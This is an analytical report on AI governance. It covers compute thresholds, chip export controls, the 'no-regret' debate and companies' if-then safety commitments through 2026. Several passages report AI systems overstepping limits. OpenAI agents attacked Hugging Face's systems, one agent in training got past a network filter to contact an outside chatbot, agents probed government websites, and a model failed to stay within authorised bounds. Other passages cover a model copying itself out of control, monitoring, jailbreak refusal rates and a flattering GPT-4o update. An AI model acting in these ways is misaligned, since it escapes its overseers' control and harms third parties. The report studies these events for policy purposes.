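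The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a developer could match it with one-eighth of the compute, and the new model would fall below the European threshold.

A prominent example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used V3 as the basis for R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American systems of the time.

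Reasoning models weakened the thresholds further because they become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a threshold for training compute does not count. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model may be well below the threshold even though it has much of the larger model's ability.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Both arguments support having another way to identify dangerous models. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, and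 California's law counts compute from later training as well as the original run.

The main criticism of compute thresholds is that they miss too much of the risk. They put little burden on small developers, and models below the threshold are regulated as much as they would be without the law. Thresholds could still do harm if officials assume that any model below them is safe. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so there was little time to test its threshold.

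### Export controls on chips

American export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022, before the 2023 lists. Muehlhauser's list proposed adding export controls on the most capable models and tracking chips, which would have made the existing chip controls easier to enforce. Supporters of the chip controls hoped that limiting China's supply would slow its military and AI projects and give American developers a longer lead, which some supporters wanted for safety reasons.

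Some evidence suggests that the US export controls on chips worked. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was access to advanced chips, not money. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that China's Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese developers wanted. But DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, and smugglers brought other chips into China. DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had not kept China out of the competition, though not how well China would have done with unlimited chips.

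Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but the effect he describes is plausible. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, so critics need to show that the controls sped up this effort, and supporters need to show that cheap imports would have slowed it.

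Whether the controls help can depend on timing. Suppose that without them China imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10, with its own production growing by 30 per cent a year. With controls it imports only 20, but its production grows by 70 per cent a year. After four years its annual supply is about 104 units with controls and 129 without. After five years it is 162 with controls and 137 without. On these invented numbers, the controls reduce China's supply for four years and then increase it. Someone who expects the most dangerous period within four years has a reason to support them, while someone who expects it in ten years could reasonably oppose them.

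American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, and a few months later it allowed them again. In December it said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case. Alternating between restriction and sales could combine the disadvantages of both, since Chinese companies would get better chips now but still have a reason to replace them later.

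### A count of nine cases

These four measures can be compared with five kinds of technical work: openness in research, training from human feedback, safety benchmarks, interpretability and monitoring written reasoning. The count below is original to this report. A case qualifies if people concerned about AI risk publicly supported it, developers or governments used it, and critics later raised a specific objection.

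Each case appears once. "Sign disputed" means some critics argued that the measure did more harm than good. "Side effects" means the measure caused a documented harm, but the main criticism was not that it did net harm. "Delivery" covers the rest, where critics mainly said the measure achieved less than its supporters had hoped.

| Main criticism | Technical cases | Governance cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
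| Delivery | Safety benchmarks, interpretability, monitoring of written reasoning | Outside audits, compute thresholds | 5 |
| Side effects | None | Dangerous capability testing | 1 |
| Sign disputed | Openness in research, training from human feedback | Chip export controls | 3 |

Two of these placements are debatable. Audits would move to "side effects" if a company or regulator had dropped a useful precaution because of an audit. Interpretability would move to "sign disputed" if the warning that it could help developers build more capable systems counted as a claim of net harm. With both changes, the totals would be three, two and four.

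All nine cases attracted criticism because the selection rule excludes any that did not, so the count can't show what share of recommended measures turn out badly. GovAI's survey alone had 50 practices, and only capability testing and model audits appear here as separate cases. Critics also have more to examine in widely used measures than in untried proposals. A criticism may be wrong, and even a correct one need not outweigh the measure's benefits.

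The three measures whose net effect is disputed, as either helpful or harmful, all affect competition between developers. Openness gave rivals the same methods, human feedback helped companies build products that attracted investment, and export controls changed who could buy chips. Their value depends on how competitors respond, which is hard to predict. The five delivery cases mainly provide information about models or select which ones to examine. These can disappoint without making anyone less safe, as long as people don't give up other precautions because of them. Capability testing also provides information, but in 2026 the testing itself put outsiders at risk.

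## Objections to the no-regret framing in AI strategy

Some critics dispute the results of a particular measure, such as chip export controls. Others object to the search for no-regret measures itself, or to claims people often make for such measures. A more careful definition of "no-regret" answers some of these objections, but no definition would answer the objection that nobody can tell whether an action does more good than harm overall.

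### Cost and displacement

A no-regret action can still displace a better one. The people who could carry it out usually have other work they could do instead, and a legislature that spends a session on one AI bill may not have time for another.

Suppose a government testing institute could assign five of its 20 engineers to spend a year designing a standard form for incident reports, which would produce a benefit of 10 units. If each engineer would otherwise have produced 1 unit that year, the project is worth 5 units more than the alternative. If each would otherwise have produced 3 units by looking for security faults in new models, the project is worth 5 units less.

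Defenders of the no-regret label can reply that the institute should compare each project with the best other work the engineers could do, and that a project which still shows a gain deserves the label. This works well if everyone has the same view of the danger. But looking for security faults is worth much more if dangerous models are two years away than if they are twenty years away. The value of the engineers' other work therefore changes between scenarios, and few projects would exceed it in all of them.

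Political attention is harder to account for, because a small law can either use up the only chance to legislate that year or give legislators the staff and allies to pass a larger one. Anyone who opposes a bill because it would displace a better one should therefore be able to say which bill that is.

A project can also draw people away from other work. Suppose a new interpretability fund attracts ten researchers who would otherwise have worked on protecting models from theft. The fund's founders thought interpretability was slightly more useful. If it is slightly less useful, the fund has done net harm, even though the research it paid for was worthwhile.

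### Scale

Measures that almost nobody opposes usually involve little sacrifice. If a large reduction in risk requires somebody to give up a lot, such as a profitable product or a military advantage, unopposed measures will not achieve it. Legislators who pass such measures may also feel they have dealt with the problem. Researchers worried about this effect, known as single-action bias, in climate adaptation.

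The best reply is that a measure can be too small to solve the problem and still be well worth taking. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and each of ten measures removes 3 per cent of whatever risk remains. Together they lower the chance to 10 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 7.4 per cent. That is far short of a 1 per cent target, but few policies of any kind do as much good.

The ten measures could do net harm if they made stronger action less likely. Suppose a licensing law would remove 80 per cent of the remaining risk. If the law had a 40 per cent chance of passing without the measures, they would do net harm only if they cut that chance to below about 10 per cent. If it had an 80 per cent chance, cutting it to below 64 per cent would be enough. On these invented numbers, supporters of modest measures should worry most about complacency when a stronger law is already likely to pass.

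### Whose regret

Suppose a law requires every new model to spend a month with outside testers. A company loses little from the delay if its rivals have to wait too, but a great deal if they don't. A government may have the same worry about foreign developers, while people who will never use the model mainly care about the danger it would pose to them without the tests. All of them could agree on what the tests achieve and still disagree about whether the law is no-regret.

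Supporters of the law can respond by listing each group's gains and losses separately and compensating those who lose, for instance by paying the testers from public funds.

Some critics doubt that such rules help even the public. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues roughly as follows:

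1. Risk management, the basis of American and European approaches to AI rules, depends on knowing the possible outcomes in advance.
2. Generative AI systems are designed to adapt and to produce endless variety, and people use them in social settings that nobody fully understands either.
3. Some harms will therefore come as a surprise, and a risk assessment before release can't prevent them.
4. Rules based on such assessments can still discourage innovation and competition.

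Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about these systems. She prefers rules for specific uses, ways to compensate people who are harmed, and insurance. On this view, the drawbacks of the risk assessment that GovAI's respondents rated highest of 50 practices could easily outweigh the benefits.

Howell's third premise applies only to dangers nobody anticipated. Testers can still find a danger they know to look for, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Insurers also struggle with uncertainty, because they need to estimate likely losses to set a premium. And insurance can't make up for a disaster that bankrupts the insurer or kills the people who would have claimed. Howell's approach is therefore more persuasive for harms such as bad medical advice than for catastrophes. Her criticism applies more to a general duty to assess every risk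 than to tests for specific dangers.

### Interaction

Measures that are each no-regret may do harm when adopted together, because the value of one can depend on which others a government or company adopts. Analysts usually judge each measure against the present world, where none of the other proposals are in place.

Suppose AI companies spend eight weeks on informal checks before releasing a model. One proposal is a set of automated tests that takes three weeks. Another is a rule that companies may release a model as soon as it passes an official test, which currently takes twelve weeks. The table gives invented values for each combination.

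| | No release rule | Release on passing the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tests | 0 | +3 |
| Automated tests | +2 | −1 |

With the automated tests alone, companies keep their usual schedule and spend the other five weeks fixing faults. With the rule alone, they wait four weeks longer than they do now, which gives software developers more time to prepare for the model. With both, companies release after three weeks and lose the time for repairs and preparation. OpenAI had a similar problem with the GPT-4o update. Each change had looked beneficial, but the combination produced a model that flattered its users.

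Checking every combination is impractical, since twelve measures form 66 pairs and 4,096 possible packages. But planners can concentrate on measures that affect the same thing, such as the release date, and introduce them one at a time. Some interactions are helpful, as when chip tracking makes a licensing law easier to enforce.

### Why DiGiovanni thinks nobody can judge the overall effect

The objections about cost, scale, baselines and interaction all assume that, with enough care, people could work out whether a measure does more good than harm. Anthony DiGiovanni disputed this in a 2025 series on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. His argument is about impartial altruism, which gives weight to all the consequences of an action, however distant. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates it in three premises:

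1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
3. Their understanding of the total consequences of any action is in fact too coarse.

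If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, or to doing nothing.

The argument depends on the difference between uncertainty and unawareness. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but can list every outcome and what it pays. Someone who funds AI safety can't do this for the distant future. The phrase "misaligned AI takes over" covers countless possible histories, some much worse than others, and an impartial altruist's values apply to the individual histories. Other histories fit no description anyone has thought of. They still contribute to the total value, so the funder can ignore them only by assuming they make no difference to the choice.

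DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way these unknown effects point is no reason to assume they cancel out, because any new discovery would upset the balance. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help a hostile system take power. This is some evidence about what else the campaigner may have missed, but it is very unclear how much they should conclude from it.

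DiGiovanni accepts that intuition is good enough for everyday choices. Nobody has considered every way a sandwich could kill them, but people understand roughly how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely. They have no such understanding or experience of civilisation after superintelligent AI. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on wars and elections, but these events depend on fairly familiar human behaviour. On the largest questions, people have often had to change their minds. Early warnings about advanced AI, for example, seemed clearly good but may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it.

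An explicit model doesn't solve the problem, because its inputs are just as uncertain. DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have the wrong aims. To estimate the effect of this research, he considers four possible long-term futures, multiplies the change in each future's probability by that future's value, and adds up the results. The table gives two of his sets of estimates, which he calls wild guesses. They differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent people.

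| Long-term future | Change in probability | Value, first set | Value, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI determines it | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people determine it | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people determine it | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research makes a rogue AI takeover less likely in both cases. It does harm in the second because the benevolent people create a less valuable future than the AI would have. Many readers will find that hard to believe, but another of DiGiovanni's comparisons doesn't depend on it. In that comparison, the research might make a takeover half a percentage point less likely, or half a percentage point more likely, perhaps because companies become complacent. The probability of "anything else" changes correspondingly, so the net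 effect is +0.0005 if a takeover becomes less likely and −0.0045 if it becomes more likely.

A funder who averaged such estimates would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and DiGiovanni sees no way to do this that isn't arbitrary. He instead keeps a set of probability distributions and applies the maximality rule. Under this rule, one action is preferable to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set (*A note against the maximality rule*, 2026). Mogensen had already used the rule in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) to question many of the priorities that effective altruists propose.

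A little more evidence does not settle a choice between incomparable actions. An extra £10 in pay should decide between two jobs that are exactly equally good, but it doesn't help someone choose between a career in music and one in law if they can't compare the two. Similarly, a slight reason to think that control research works would leave DiGiovanni's funder undecided.

He applies the same reasoning to strategies people choose because they know too little to act. Building a movement can draw attention to dangerous ideas. Even saving money could inspire others to save instead of paying for something urgent. If he is right, Bostrom's capacity building and MacAskill's advice to learn more and keep options open are no more robust than control research.

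DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgement about which action has the best overall consequences. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and care for those they love, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

### Greaves and MacAskill's contrary view

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no plausible degree of imprecision would defeat the case for trying to improve the far future. For example, they thought that no reasonable set of probability distributions would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk saved only one life per $100,000. In 2025 they added that unawareness is no more fundamental a problem for expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information but can still weigh the possibilities.

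DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. Their figure is a lower limit on the benefit, which doesn't help if some reasonable distribution makes the benefit negative. DiGiovanni answers the later argument by saying that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing, as the roulette player can.

DiGiovanni's worry about backfiring has some support, since critics dispute whether openness in AI research and chip export controls did more good than harm. But these disputes are about particular measures and are much weaker evidence about AI safety spending as a whole. Under the maximality rule, though, DiGiovanni doesn't have to show that the spending probably does harm, only that it does on one reasonable probability distribution. Several critics have asked why one distribution should count for so much.

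### What other critics answered

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays. The three judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, saw promise in the winning essays, but according to *Results* their minds "have not been significantly changed". This is weak evidence that the argument withstands criticism, since DiGiovanni was judging objections to his own work and Mogensen had reached a similar conclusion in 2019.

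Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that people can sometimes justify a preference even under the maximality rule. Suppose there are two reasonable distributions, and the options have these invented expected values:

| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Support a careful AI company | 10 | 0 |
| Campaign for a slowdown | 0 | 10 |
| Run a training course | 4 | 4 |
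| Toss a coin between the company and the campaign | 5 | 5 |

Under the maximality rule, none of the first three options is better than another. But the coin toss is better than the training course under both distributions, which is a reason to reject the course. This is also awkward for no-regret planning, because the course is the only one of the three that beats doing nothing under both. If the company and the campaign each scored −6 where they now score 0, the toss would be worth only 2 and would no longer beat the course. One of the judges had a similar concern, that an action can be the best under one distribution and terrible under another.

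Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that the rule's result can change abruptly. If 999 distributions favour an action and one does not, the rule treats the action as incomparable with its alternative, but removing that one would produce a clear preference. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Vinding suggests a graded comparison. One version takes the range of expected values for each of two actions and divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If one action ranges from −1 to 9 and the other from −3 to 3, the result is (4 − 0)/(5 + 3), or 0.5. A value of 1 means the ranges just touch. A judge replied that the ends of such ranges are too vague to locate their midpoints.

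The essay that shared second prize with Vinding's defends a form of "bracketing", or setting aside the effects that nobody can judge. In this version, an action is preferable if people can expect it to be better for someone and can't expect it to be worse for anyone. DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing gives clear guidance, because the many ways to divide up the effects can favour different actions. A donation to prevent malaria, for instance, may be good for some people in the distant future and bad for others.

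Other critics think the conclusion is too implausible to accept. In the discussion of the 2025 series, a reader asked whether torturing his family and friends could be as good, impartially, as giving $100 to a charity for shrimp. DiGiovanni replied that the comparison is indeterminate on impartial grounds, though conscience and other moral norms forbid the torture. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares his argument to radical scepticism, the view that we cannot even know that the external world exists. Most people reject that view even though they cannot disprove it.

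DiGiovanni answers that people can't perceive the total consequences of an action the way they perceive a table. A judgement about the total depends on judgements about the separate consequences, so he thinks people can't simply trust their intuition about it. This is a fair reply to someone who relies only on intuition. But the first premise, that a preference must be based on what an idealised self would conclude, also needs support, and DiGiovanni admits he is relatively confused about it.

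*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a lack of thinking time. West argues that people can estimate how much they may have missed and use the estimate to decide how long to deliberate. That could work for implications of facts they already know, but is less likely to help with discoveries that depend on evidence nobody has yet.

### The label, the lists and every plan

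The objections about cost and about whose regret counts apply to the label "no-regret". A supporter of a measure can answer them by saying who gains, who loses, and what else the same people and money could have achieved, but then there is little need to call the measure no-regret.

The objections about scale and interaction apply to particular lists, so planners can meet them by adding a stronger measure or removing one that combines badly with the rest. Howell's criticism also applies to some lists more than others, since it counts against a general duty to assess risks but not against compensation for people AI has harmed.

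DiGiovanni's argument would apply to every plan, including waiting, doing more research and doing nothing, so it can't help an impartial altruist decide whether to pass an audit law. But it does count against the claim that a measure is robustly good for the long-term future. The claim that better software security will mean fewer successful attacks on hospitals over the next five years is much safer, because people understand how such attacks work and can count them.

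## Policies that wait for a trigger, 2023 to 2026

A government that can't tell whether a strict AI law would do more good than harm can still decide now which future event would justify one. The Environment Agency planned London's flood defences this way, postponing the most expensive structures until the sea rises enough to make them necessary. Such a plan doesn't require measures that are good in every scenario. AI companies have made similar promises since 2023. By September 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its strictest promise, and OpenAI had built a model that met the highest danger level in its own rules.

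### Proposals to simulate AI policy

In 2023 a series of forum posts proposed using the water planners' methods, including robust decision making (RDM), for AI governance. Researchers would build a computer model in which governments, companies and members of the public follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would search for packages of policies that couldn't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, and researchers would then retest those packages in tens of thousands of futures. The author outlined how this might work for fairness between demographic groups and for existential risk, and called the outline very rough. The posts contain no simulation results, so they don't show that any AI policy is robust.

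Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also recommends RDM, but as a way of thinking, and runs no simulation either. Mengesha argues that AI companies have useful internal triggers, but that nobody has agreed what different organisations should do when prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

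Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. An authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own threshold was reached.

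Such a registry could have helped during the attack on Hugging Face a few months later. For several days, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Each company could have found whom to contact in plans filed in advance, though the plans would not have helped OpenAI notice the agents sooner.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they can't carry out, or lobby for mild scenarios. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest a further problem. Players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe, and when they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.

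A later forum post proposed building an open-source simulation for AI policy think tanks, or starting a consultancy to adapt one for them. Its author knew of nobody doing such work. RDM for AI was therefore still mostly a proposal three years after the first posts. A main obstacle is that there is still no reliable model of how companies and governments would respond to a new rule.

### What an if-then commitment contains

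Companies adopted a simpler approach that needs no simulation, the if-then commitment, which is a promise to take stated precautions if an AI system turns out to have a stated capability. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

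OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It concerns only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For cyberattacks, the framework has four main parts:

- A capability threshold. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a broad goal.
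- Tests. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. Experts can then investigate further. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound, because better tools might later bring out more of a model's ability.
- Required safeguards. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI must have effective protections before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development.
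- A consequence if the safeguards are missing. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model would need.

Exceeding a threshold score on a test does not automatically stop anything at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

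OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the rival had done this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

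Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with precautions for increasingly capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

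The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was much broader because it could apply in an ordinary race between companies.

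The early policy also called for a buffer, so that tests would warn of a dangerous capability before a sixfold increase in scale could produce it. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to provide this buffer and that its methods could not confidently predict one. One round of tests was also three days late. Anthropic responded in 2024 by extending the usual interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush them.

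The commitment led Anthropic to activate its third level of safeguards in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models had passed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for this level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the promise easier to keep.

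Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of the policy describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available before the trials finish.

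Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

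Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
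- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation in which people worried about AI have most wanted someone to slow down. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but every company has that freedom, so this doesn't restore the pledge.

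Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals and a report, every three to six months, on the risks of its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged a company from declaring a threshold passed, since it would then have to pause.

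If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, removing the pledge took away little protection, but the old policy also promised more than anyone could rely on. Anthropic kept its commitment at the third level, where the safeguards were manageable, and rewrote the policy before reaching levels where they might not be.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

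OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirms that Astra had met the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer.

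Read strictly, OpenAI's rule required it to halt all development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the changes.

OpenAI had already built Astra when its September post explained which safeguards a model rated Critical needs and announced that Astra's were sufficient. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating in August, but one purpose of setting a rule in advance is to prevent a company from choosing the standard when it already has a product to release.

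The post also leaves out how effective the safeguards had to be. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would work about 59 per cent of the time. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and monitoring. But without a pass mark set beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was better or worse than the company had required.

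When OpenAI released Astra in September, it initially gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The threshold thus led to a limited release with extra checks, which gave up less than keeping the model off the market would have.

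### Did a threshold or an incident cause the pauses?

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table lists them separately because they stopped for different reasons. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI paused | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack | The incident |
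| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | For two weeks, as announced on 18 August | Mainly the incident |
| Internal work on Astra without the new security controls | From 7 August | Test results near the Critical threshold |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The incident and Astra's test results |
| Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | September | Further incidents |

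The second row is the least clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI said the same pause followed the attack and did not mention the threshold.

Press reports disagreed about what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That decision did follow tests, but they measured the model's behaviour rather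 than its capability.

Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations in July also followed an incident. Only the 7 August restrictions clearly followed a threshold that a company had set in advance, and OpenAI still chose much of the response at the time.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the thresholds. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never rated any earlier model Critical, so a company that waited for a Critical rating before securing its training systems would have acted too late. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model at the High level, but only for large-scale internal use. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

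OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which is estimated to need about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company might hesitate to commit that much over an ambiguous test result. Most of the pauses followed an incident, probably because an incident is harder to dispute, but by then the agents had already broken into someone else's systems.

### How early a trigger has to be

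The trigger for replacing a sea wall was the wall's limit minus the expected rise during construction. AI capabilities have tended to grow by doubling, so the calculation is different. If a signpost doubles every d months and a safeguard takes L months to build, then

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L/d).

If the signpost doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year to build, the signpost will double three times before the safeguard is ready, so the trigger must be one-eighth of the dangerous level.

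METR's time horizon is one possible signpost. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Recent estimates have it doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. The table gives the trigger as a percentage of the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | Six months to build | One year to build | Two years to build |
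|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |

Suppose a company decided that models would need much stronger security once they could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, and the security takes a year to build, the company should start when models can complete five-hour tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours. With the same doubling time, models would reach 40 hours about seven months later, so a company that started work in February would finish five months late.

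A mistake about the growth rate has a similar effect. A planner who needed a year to do the work and assumed a seven-month doubling time would set the trigger at 30 per cent of the dangerous level. If the real doubling time was four months, the planner would have about seven months.

The trigger must also allow for the interval between tests, because a model may pass it the day after one test and nobody will know until the next. If the safeguard takes a year and tests are three months apart, the company must allow for up to 15 months and set the trigger at about one-thirteenth of the dangerous level. With tests six months apart, the trigger must be about one twenty-third of that level. Anthropic's longer interval may have improved its tests, but it also required an earlier trigger.

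METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Under the one-eighth rule, a reliable trigger therefore works only for dangerous levels up to 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. If the dangerous level is 480 hours, about three months of full-time work, the trigger should be 60 hours, which METR can't yet measure reliably.

A company could instead act at 16 hours, the highest value it can trust, but this would be about eight months too early if the dangerous level were 480 hours. Acting that early might be acceptable for a safeguard that is useful anyway, such as better protection against theft, but much harder to justify for a pause. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so a company with this rule would already have had to act.

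These calculations assume that someone knows which capability level is dangerous. METR's horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, but a model could do serious harm with a short task or complete a long one harmlessly. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework defines its thresholds in hours. The calculations are most useful for showing how quickly growing capabilities make a threshold too late when safeguards are slow to build.

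### Conditions for a trigger to work

A policy that waits for a trigger needs an indicator people can read, enough time to respond, and someone obliged to act. If these three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the policy works only about a third of the time.

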